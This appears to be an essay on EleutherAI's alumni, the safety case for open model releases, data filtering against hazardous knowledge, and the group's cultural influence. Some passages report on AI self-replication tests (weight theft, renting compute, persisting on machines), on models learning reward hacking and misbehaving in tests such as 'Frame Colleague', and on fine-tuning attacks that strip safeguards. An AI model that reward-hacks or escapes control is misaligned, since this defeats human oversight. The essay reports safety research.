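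Black's early work there was on whether AI agents could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided this into getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, installing them on new machines, and staying on those machines, and wrote 86 tasks to test these abilities. The five leading models they tested in 2025 could rent cloud computers and steal weights protected by simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. They concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving fast. AISI later reported further rapid gains in self-replication skills, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, so the 2025 results are out of date.

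Black has since worked on a subject closer to Gao's. Anthropic had reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic's models and training methods are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with two open models from Ai2's Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

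In one version, the instructions described three ways to cheat and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway in most runs. In another version, the researchers left the ways to cheat out of the instructions and instead trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. The Olmo models learned to cheat, but the GPT-OSS models did not.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the version with invented documents, the Olmo models' overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. A single test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the increase, and one model misbehaved on it 65% of the time. Golechha and colleagues therefore confirmed that cheating is easy to teach, but only partly confirmed that it leads to wider misbehaviour.

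### Schoelkopf at Anthropic

Schoelkopf joined EleutherAI as a research scientist in September 2022, while still an undergraduate at Yale. According to *Hailey Schoelkopf Resume* (Schoelkopf, 2024), the work included helping to lead Pythia and the LM Evaluation Harness, training models on up to 256 chips, and writing guides for newcomers to large-scale training. Schoelkopf was still at EleutherAI in September 2024.

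A Princeton University website now lists Schoelkopf at Anthropic but doesn't name a team. Schoelkopf's earlier work doesn't indicate which kind of team it is, because the ability to run large training jobs and design reliable tests would be useful both to a safety team and to a team building the next model.

### What they took with them, and what the server lost

Much of what members took with them was practical experience. In the 2022 interview, Leahy said most of his competitive advantage came from building models and studying them closely rather than from reading papers about them.

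This experience was just as useful for making AI more capable. Wang went from building GPT-J to working on language models at OpenAI. In July 2021, OpenAI released some image models after judging that they could draw only a fixed set of subjects. Within six days, an EleutherAI member called RiversHaveWings had found a way to make them draw from any written description. EleutherAI says Stability AI let the people it hired release their work openly, but image research gradually moved off EleutherAI's server.

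The people who left also stayed in touch. Gao's reward-model paper thanks Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who had worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, and the paper on sparse weights thanks Sharkey, Bushnaq and Riggs. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 30 authors for the 2024 paper *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, including Biderman, Schoelkopf, Gao and Black.

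Their new employers allowed some openness. Gao did the reward-model experiments on OpenAI's private GPT-3 models, so outsiders could read the formulas but not repeat the work exactly. The release of the sparse models was much more open. Black's team at AISI published its models, data and test code, but kept its training code private because that code was tied to the institute's internal systems. It gave instructions for repeating the training with the open library TRL. It also admitted that its most extreme examples of misbehaviour came from a setting it had run by mistake. In *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, Cooney credits Black with the original idea for another AISI release, a tool for reading and changing a model's activations as it runs.

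These later releases did not make up for the alignment research the server had lost. EleutherAI admitted that the departures had left it "not in a good position" to do alignment research outside interpretability. It began to rebuild in the second half of 2022 with a project based on Minetest, an open-source game engine, to study whether an AI agent would tamper with its own reward.

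## Did open models help safety more than they sped up AI?

Nobody can answer this for certain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without EleutherAI. Its models gave safety researchers something to study when there were few alternatives. They probably did little to speed up the leading laboratories, which already had better models. The effect of EleutherAI's example is harder to judge, since other developers now release models far more capable than any it built.

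### The argument of 2021

EleutherAI defended its releases with three main claims:

- Safety researchers outside the big companies need real models to study.
- Those companies have reasons to play down the risks of their own models.
- Other people would soon build similar models anyway, so holding one back would achieve little.

At the time, EleutherAI was "quite certain" that building and releasing a large model would do more good than harm.

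Researchers did use the models. In a 2022 interview, Leahy pointed to a GPT-J study from David Bau's laboratory on editing what a model knows, and to Redwood Research's work with GPT-Neo. Researchers later used Pythia to study memorisation and for early work on sparse autoencoders.

The total amount of this safety research is harder to estimate. EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers of its own, but gives no count of the safety papers other people wrote using the models. Downloads are a poor substitute because an automated test can download the same model many times, and a download for a story-writing app counts the same as one for an interpretability study.

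Other developers deserve part of the credit. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* thinks much of the research on defending language models against hostile prompts would have been impossible without Meta's Llama models. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data and models to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test ways to fix it. Both cases support the claim that outsiders need open models, but neither depended on EleutherAI's models.

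Researchers who rely on a company's model also have to accept its restrictions. Kyle O'Brien, a safety researcher who has worked with EleutherAI, reports in a brief post (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable flags some of his requests for help speeding up training code. He needs the code for safety research and doesn't yet know how much the restriction will slow him down.

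### Did companies play down the risks?

EleutherAI's *Year One* (2021) says for-profit developers have "explicit incentives to downplay risks and discourage security probing". The incentive is real, but by 2025 the biggest companies were warning the public about their own models. EleutherAI cites three examples. Google said that within months a revised model might be able to give novices dangerous help. Anthropic tightened its protections because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people who have basic scientific training obtain weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

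The companies have been less willing to publish the details outsiders would need to check their safeguards. Several say they remove harmful text from their training data, but EleutherAI found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how they found it, or how they tested the results. These omissions are a better reason for independent research than the suspicion that companies would deny the danger.

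### Would others have released similar models?

In 2021 EleutherAI listed six large models from other developers, including Microsoft's Turing-NLG and Huawei's PanGu-α. It also cited OpenAI's estimate that OpenAI had at most a six-month lead over anyone trying to copy its work. The list was good evidence that rich organisations could build such models, but weaker evidence that they would give them away.

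FairSeq's 13-billion-parameter model was already public when EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, and other groups released larger open models within the year. Without GPT-NeoX-20B, researchers would have had to use a somewhat smaller model for a few months.

The later releases were not entirely independent of EleutherAI, which says its members contributed to BLOOM, BigScience's open model on the scale of GPT-3. BLOOM might have appeared later or turned out worse without them. Meta's OPT-175B is better evidence for EleutherAI's prediction, because Meta had the staff and money to build it alone.

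*Publication decisions for large language models* roughly estimates how much openness speeds up other developers. If OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI might have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a 90% range of one to six months. Meta might have finished OPT-175B only about two weeks sooner, with a range of one to six weeks, because its team was larger and more experienced. EleutherAI was delayed by about another month because it lacked training data and the code to process it.

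These are one person's guesses about the effects of OpenAI's secrecy, not measurements of the effects of EleutherAI's openness. But if EleutherAI's code and data had similar effects, they saved small teams months and large companies weeks. Laboratories that had already built a model like GPT-3 had even less to gain. The same person thinks that publishing a model's weights speeds up progress on the tasks people use it for, which is a separate kind of acceleration that doesn't require a frontier laboratory.

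### The case against release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or stop anyone from retraining the model. A mistaken release is therefore much harder to correct than a mistaken decision to withhold a model.

Nothing catastrophic followed from GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B, so EleutherAI seems to have judged models of that size correctly. It had promised not to release anything vastly larger than existing models, but that promise didn't bind other developers. By 2025, according to research EleutherAI cites, open models were only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

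EleutherAI's work also contributed to commercial products. EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B a week before it published the weights, and in the meantime sent people to GooseAI, a service run by the companies CoreWeave and Anlatan. Businesses could therefore use the model before researchers could inspect it. AI companies also trained models on the Pile, and several EleutherAI engineers later joined such companies.

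EleutherAI also helped make open release normal, including among groups that did not accept the limits in its own, more cautious argument. Leahy said in 2022 that several groups descended from or related to EleutherAI believed in releasing things by default. He strongly disagreed and thought some of what they were making was a bad idea.

### Leahy's reply, and an attempt to add it all up

Leahy thought critics who accused EleutherAI of drawing attention to large models were judging with hindsight. In his view, people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already understood how much they could gain by making models bigger, but the alignment community had missed it.

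He also said EleutherAI was the first to make at least two discoveries that could improve AI capabilities, and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The group later published this idea. If Leahy's account is right, members of a public server could keep a secret for a while, but this is weak evidence that they could keep a more dangerous one for years.

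He was less sure about GPT-J. He said its release "may have been a mistake", although he didn't think it was, and that he had no ideological commitment to defending it. By then his new company, Conjecture, kept its models private by default. His later campaign to ban superintelligence is consistent with not regretting GPT-J, which was nowhere near that powerful.

Leahy's interviewer tried to quantify EleutherAI's effects. In the table, −1 represents the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, and positive numbers represent benefits to alignment.

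| Effect | Estimated range |
|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Interesting more researchers in larger models | −0.1 to −0.025 |
| Models that EleutherAI might release later | −1 to −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 to 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 to 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in methods for current AI | 0.1 to 0.5 |
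| Giving both groups a place to talk | 0.35 to 0.8 |
| Total | −1 to 3.275 |

The interviewer concluded that EleutherAI was plausibly good overall. But the top four rows, which cover the data, the models and the interest in scaling, add up to between −1.9 and −0.025. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from the people and the server, so the estimate is a stronger argument for EleutherAI than for releasing models. The numbers are guesses, and the interviewer acknowledged that ranges shouldn't simply be added together. The estimate also dates from 2022, before Pythia came out.

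The interviewer also wondered whether the group had any choice about release once volunteers had spent months on a model, since it could hardly have told them at the end that it would not publish their work. A reader replied that this was a good description of how people come to create catastrophic risks in general. A group that might not release a model has to say so before it recruits volunteers.

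### Books3 and the Common Pile

The Pile also harmed people outside AI. EleutherAI had included the Books3 collection without the writers' permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) recounts that rights holders later used the DMCA, a US copyright law, to have copies of the Pile removed from the internet. EleutherAI was an easier target than OpenAI because anyone could see what the Pile contained.

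EleutherAI's answer was the Common Pile, built with the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, Ai2 and others. It contains about 8 terabytes of text, more than eight times as much as the Pile, from 30 sources. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The sources include government documents, patents, old books, research papers, code, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

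The team often struggled to tell whether a licence was genuine. People sometimes repost a copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering", so the team left out some large collections whose labels they didn't trust. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons licences, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They acknowledge that some mistakes probably remain, and that an author who chose an open licence may never have thought about AI training.

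To test whether such text was good enough, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on coding and academic knowledge but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

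The second Comma model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. The team also trained smaller models on several datasets under identical conditions, and the Common Pile model beat the Pile model on all but two tests. EleutherAI therefore did not have to accept a worse dataset to get a legal one.

These results don't show that open text is enough for today's best models. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat the Comma models on most tests. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns. Developers who want to use only open text will need to find much more of it.

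### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is EleutherAI's attempt to reduce the danger of releasing model weights, which can't be taken back once they are public. The researchers worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on an idea of Biderman's. Anyone with a copy of a model can usually remove safeguards added after training by retraining it for a few hundred steps or fewer, so the researchers filtered the training data instead.

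The test case was biology that could be relevant to weapons, and the filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for a list of technical terms and cleared the more than 90% of documents that didn't need further review. A small language model then screened the rest to separate hazardous material from ordinary biology. This second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model.

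The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using the same design as Pythia. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the strictest filter, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. This also removed a lot of harmless science, but it did not noticeably lower the model's scores on general tests.

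The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public exam of harmless questions related to dangerous biology. But a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

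The researchers then tried to undo the protection from filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards.

Filtering was compared mainly with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activations. The two methods failed in different situations.

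| What someone does to the model | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it on unrelated, harmless text | Knowledge stays out | Knowledge soon returns |
| Trains it on relevant science | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Puts the relevant information in the prompt | Model uses it | Model mostly fails to use it |
| Trains it on relevant science and puts information in the prompt | Model uses it | Model uses it |

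Using both methods gave the best protection overall, but even the combination failed against the attack in the last row.

### How much protection does this give?

Ten thousand steps is a lot only by the standard of earlier safeguards. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The exam and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. They did not test how much material an attacker would need.

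Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. EleutherAI's team suspects that a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or obey a harmful request, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that developers can remove. The team also tried adding false documents about the hazardous subjects, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

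The models were small and weaker than others of their size. One reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a more capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general science. Developers could prevent that only by making the model worse at science or reasoning, which would defeat the purpose of building a capable model. The models in the experiments were too weak to test whether a more capable one could work out the missing knowledge.

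O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, now worries that the paper was too optimistic. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued that giving a model dangerous documents would add little, since anyone who had the documents could read them. By autumn 2026 he was using a team of AI agents to run his experiments around the clock, and they helped him greatly even though he could already code. An agent could also help someone act on dangerous information they already had. He concluded that filtering is not enough, citing *Deep Ignorance* and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

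O'Brien is also concerned that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, said it had filtered data to limit a new model's hacking ability, but he thought the company's own test results looked weak. Another reader knew of few open-model developers that had said much about filtering, so the more common problem may be that developers don't filter their data.

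EleutherAI and FAR.AI now support more work of this kind through their Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator. Thinking Machines, an American AI company that releases open models, is also funding research in this area. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company cites *Deep Ignorance* and asks for filters that can find hazardous text without discarding large amounts of useful science.

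Until such methods work, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports each time. EleutherAI also decided case by case in 2021, but it relied mainly on GPT-3 having existed for a year without causing a disaster. A developer releasing one of the most capable models has no such precedent, so it must test its own model.

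## Did EleutherAI's culture shape the groups that came from it?

EleutherAI's culture shaped CarperAI and Conjecture. CarperAI kept much of the server's way of working, while Conjecture was partly a reaction against it. Apollo and ControlAI show little sign of the server's influence in how they work. In March 2023 EleutherAI called itself a "template" for new organisations, but the word fits only CarperAI among these four groups.

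### What would count as influence?

Two groups can work the same way without either having learned from the other. Most machine-learning researchers publish their papers, for example, so an EleutherAI offshoot doing so is weak evidence of influence. The case is stronger if people from the server helped run the new group, the practice is uncommon elsewhere, and someone who took part attributes it to EleutherAI.

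Such testimony is rare, but it can settle whether one group influenced another. Leake, for example, called Conjecture's infohazard policy a precedent when founding Orthogonal.

A group can also learn from a culture by deciding to do the opposite. Testimony matters even more in that case, because the influence can't be inferred from a resemblance.

### Five groups compared

| | EleutherAI | CarperAI | Conjecture | Apollo | ControlAI |
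|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by default | Discussions and projects | Software; otherwise unknown | Nothing until an internal review | Unknown; founders promised a policy | Unknown; publishes plans and campaign texts |
| Code and models | Releases both | Released its libraries and helped make StableVicuna | Kept models and some code private | Released code for some research | None known |
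| Degree needed for a job | Unknown; volunteers need none | Unknown | Apparently not | No | Unknown |
| How outsiders take part | Read, comment, join or start projects | Volunteered | Commented on posts, tested products, joined Refine | No open projects known | Write to lawmakers |
| Who chooses the work | Members for their own projects, staff for the main software | Unknown | The founders | Staff lead projects under the chief executive | Unknown |

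The entries come from different years, and "unknown" does not mean "no". ControlAI's column has too little information to support any conclusion about its culture. Leahy works there, and Alfour, who met Leahy through EleutherAI, advises it, according to Clearer Thinking. But nothing on record shows that they brought the server's working habits with them.

The row on degrees seems to support the idea that EleutherAI's culture shaped these groups. In *Unusual Talent*, an advertisement reposted on a jobs site, Conjecture invited people to apply whether or not they specialised in AI. In *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an advertisement from autumn 2025, Apollo said it required no formal background and welcomed self-taught candidates.

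Both companies were still very selective. Conjecture wanted fast learners and suggested that applicants might show this by winning difficult programming or mathematics contests. Apollo gave applicants a take-home test and five interviews, and expected them to have already designed and run experiments. On EleutherAI's server, people could start on a project and show their ability as they worked. Hiring people without degrees was also fairly common in AI safety. Redwood Research, which did not come from EleutherAI, had hired many people with no research experience.

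The companies also assigned work differently from the server. Apollo's staff lead individual projects, but Hobbhahn manages the team. In *Deployed Engineer*, Conjecture offered applicants something like being chief technology officer of their own small start-up, but the job was to solve clients' problems.

### What CarperAI kept

CarperAI is the clearest case of a group copying EleutherAI's culture. Castricato had run research on EleutherAI's server before starting CarperAI, and co-wrote, with Phang and three others, the paper that defends doing science in public. CarperAI gave away its software and had about three times as many volunteers as paid staff.

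CarperAI's name seems to echo that of CARP, an EleutherAI project. The CARP team told EleutherAI that it had learned to manage open-source projects there, experience it had thought would be "near impossible to achieve elsewhere".

The free software is weak evidence of EleutherAI's influence by itself, because programmers were giving code away long before EleutherAI existed. Phang and colleagues compare their own methods to the development of the Linux operating system. They also recall that forty machine-learning researchers resigned from the editorial board of a journal that charged for access, to support a free one. CarperAI could have learned to share its work from either tradition. Bringing dozens of volunteers into a research laboratory was much less common, so it is better evidence.

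However, Phang and colleagues describe CarperAI as a laboratory within EleutherAI. If so, the resemblance is partly EleutherAI carrying on as before, rather than its culture spreading to another group. CarperAI also changed as it grew. It had paid staff and a corporate backer, and it designed trlX for companies with far more GPUs than a hobbyist could afford.

OpenBioML may be a clearer example of the influence of EleutherAI's culture. According to EleutherAI, OpenBioML began as a separate Discord server for the volunteers rebuilding AlphaFold2, and became a place where open-source AI developers and biologists could meet. Other members started small communities around single projects, such as the language model RWKV. These groups seem to have stayed closer to the original server's culture than Conjecture or Apollo did, but they did not focus on AI safety.

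### What Conjecture rejected

Leahy said in a 2022 interview that Conjecture grew largely out of problems he had met at EleutherAI. Once volunteers had jobs and social lives again after the pandemic, he said, they did not want to come home and spend two hours fixing a tedious bug, which was one reason for Conjecture's paid jobs. He also told readers of Conjecture's launch announcement that EleutherAI had had trouble handling infohazards, which was one reason for Conjecture's secrecy.

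Biderman's choices suggest that a more structured organization didn't have to be secretive. EleutherAI says she eventually agreed with Leahy that the server was too chaotic and unstructured, but her institute paid people without making its research secret.

Experience on the server therefore explains Conjecture's hiring well but only partly explains its infohazard policy. Leahy's fear of speeding up AGI and his view of how much an open group could safely discuss must also have influenced the policy.

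Conjecture's policy named the public channels of EleutherAI's Discord as places where staff could share only public information. In his farewell to EleutherAI, though, Leahy invited members to join a Conjecture Discord server where the public could test the company's tools and products.

### An older model for the secrecy

Conjecture's rule resembles one that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted in 2018. MIRI called its research "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 update our new research directions*, and Conjecture called its publication model "non-disclosure-by-default".

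The resemblance is meaningful because the practice was unusual. AI researchers routinely put their papers online for anyone to read, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI's decision as the most extreme response it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous research.

Conjecture's policy doesn't credit MIRI, but there are signs of a connection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, commented on a draft, and Conjecture considered him as an outside reviewer. The policy also lists functional decision theory, which MIRI counts among its own contributions, as one of the ideas behind it. Under this theory, a person should choose as if also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Conjecture used it to remind staff that one leak could spoil things for everybody.

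Both organisations feared that alignment research might help people build more powerful AI. MIRI drew a comparison with probability theory, which doesn't by itself tell anyone how to classify a picture of a cat but later became central to machine learning. An insight about alignment might prove just as useful for building AI, and it could take years to find out.

But MIRI also thought secrecy helped people think. Its researchers had been holding back from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. At closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely. MIRI therefore wanted researchers to share ideas with one another first, then assess the danger before telling outsiders.

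Conjecture also barred its staff from discussing secret projects even with colleagues. MIRI's reasoning doesn't support this internal secrecy, which might bring back the hesitation MIRI was trying to remove. The anonymous critics of 2023 thought it was more like the secrecy in hedge funds and classified government research.

Leahy also had a reason for the policy that was unrelated to EleutherAI. He had heard secondhand that safety researchers at DeepMind wanted to withhold its paper on the best ratio of training text to parameters, and that colleagues working on capabilities had objected. He wanted people at Conjecture to be able to ask for secrecy without harming their careers.

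MIRI is therefore the likeliest model for the basic rule, and the server is one of several reasons Leahy wanted such a rule.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Conjecture also drew a good deal on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which it chose as its main place to publish. Leahy said that a single hiring post on LessWrong had brought in many applicants, about a third of them really good. People who joined this way may have learned their habits on the forums rather than on EleutherAI's server.

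EleutherAI's influence is hard to separate from that of the forums, because the forums had influenced EleutherAI first. In its 2021 retrospective, EleutherAI joked about functional decision theory and cited a post on the Alignment Forum as its first contribution to the alignment community. When Conjecture's staff used ideas from the forums, they could have picked them up there or from friends on EleutherAI's server.

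In late 2022, Conjecture decided to publish quick, unfinished work. Its founders credited conversations with other researchers for the decision, though it looked like a return to the habits of EleutherAI's server. Without their account, it would have been easy to credit EleutherAI.

### London, Anthropic and the investors

Many safety researchers were working in London by the time Apollo started in 2023, and its employees could easily have picked up habits from them. *Conjecture second hiring round*, from late 2022, described a growing alignment scene in the city, and fellows from the MATS programme worked across the street from Conjecture's office. Apollo later shared a building with the London Initiative for Safe AI, another hub for safety research.

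The MATS explanation overlaps with the EleutherAI one, however. Conjecture, a company run by former EleutherAI members, was the financial sponsor of the London group, so it helped create the scene that may have influenced Apollo. This still falls far short of showing that EleutherAI's culture reached Apollo through MATS.

The interpretability research that Sharkey and his colleagues took to Apollo was more likely inspired by Anthropic than by EleutherAI's server, because Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition had prompted their work on sparse autoencoders.

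Investors influenced Conjecture's form. Leahy had thought about starting a company in EleutherAI's early days but put the idea aside. In autumn 2021 Nat Friedman, then head of the software site GitHub, wrote to EleutherAI to offer help. He and Leahy were both in Germany, so they met for coffee, and Friedman asked whether Leahy had considered founding a company. He then invited Leahy to California, where he could also speak to grantmakers.

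EleutherAI's reputation led to this meeting, but its culture doesn't explain why Conjecture sold products. According to *Conjecture second hiring round*, the company needed them to keep paying for research. Leahy also thought a for-profit company could more easily hire people and survive in the long run. He noted that the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, was encouraging non-profits to consider a for-profit structure.

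The 2023 critics thought Leahy had brought worse habits from EleutherAI and was again expanding before he had useful alignment results and relying on backers with different goals. Their example from EleutherAI was CoreWeave, which had lent the group its chips and then sold access to the resulting model.

The similarity is real, but venture-backed start-ups often grow before they have proved much. Leahy also had his own reason for expanding. He compared funding many different teams to rolling many dice in the hope of a high number.

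### Did the server make alignment respectable?

Leahy made a larger claim about EleutherAI's influence on the people who passed through it. In the 2022 interview, he said he had deliberately created a place that respected machine-learning researchers and their customs but gave alignment high status. The members built real models, so engineers would listen to them when they might have dismissed a philosopher. As a result, he said, many people in machine learning, including several professors he did not name, had begun to take alignment seriously.

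Purohit's account supports him, since Purohit first paid attention to AI safety because of the server. A remark that EleutherAI quoted in 2021 also supports him. A user called Zermelane found the server "unexpectedly terrifying" because members would discuss practical work and then joke just as happily about AGI taking the Earth apart. Members could evidently talk about the subject without embarrassment, but their jokes don't show that they worked on AI safety.

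Most members' accounts offer less support for Leahy's view. Ten people wrote personal reflections for the 2021 retrospective, and only Purohit describes a new interest in safety. Gao mentions alignment as one of several subjects people discussed. Most of the others write about friendship, engineering or the excitement of doing something ambitious.

Three of the eight reflections in the second retrospective mention alignment, but none of the three writers says the server persuaded them that alignment mattered. For people like Nora Belrose, one of the three, the server was somewhere to work on a problem they already cared about. Belrose told EleutherAI that too many people concerned about alignment considered open models harmful, and valued the server because it combined safety research with openness.

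These 18 reflections are a poor sample because EleutherAI chose whom to ask. It also did not ask specifically about alignment, so a member could have changed their mind without mentioning it. Still, if many members had changed their minds, it would probably have come up in more of the reflections.

EleutherAI has also described its priorities in different ways. In 2021 it wrote that safety had always been a primary motivation. Two years later, EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* said that many core members had considered alignment important at first, but that it "was not the primary focus". Both could be true if the founders worried about safety while most of the daily work was building models.

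The later post does describe a real change, in which alignment spread from one channel to many and eventually became the main concern of much of the leadership. The post also suggests that engineers could get involved through interpretability, which was especially easy for machine-learning researchers to take up because they could use their existing skills. By early 2023, nearly a dozen people on the server were working on interpretability papers.

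Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy, made the claim more cautiously, writing that "some fraction" of people at EleutherAI truly cared about alignment. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI said in 2023 that EleutherAI had more or less split in two, with people interested in capabilities joining his company and those interested in alignment joining Conjecture. This oversimplifies what happened, since Gao went to OpenAI and others stayed, but it suggests that many members had not changed their priorities.

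The best evidence for Leahy's view is the comparison with similar groups. BigScience and LAION also brought volunteers together to build open models or datasets, yet Phang and colleagues found little or no interest in technical alignment at either. Building open models evidently doesn't by itself lead volunteers to take up alignment, so the founders' interest in it probably made a difference at EleutherAI. But the founders may have attracted people who already shared that interest. The simplest way to find out would be to ask members whether they were already interested in alignment when they joined, which nobody seems to have done.
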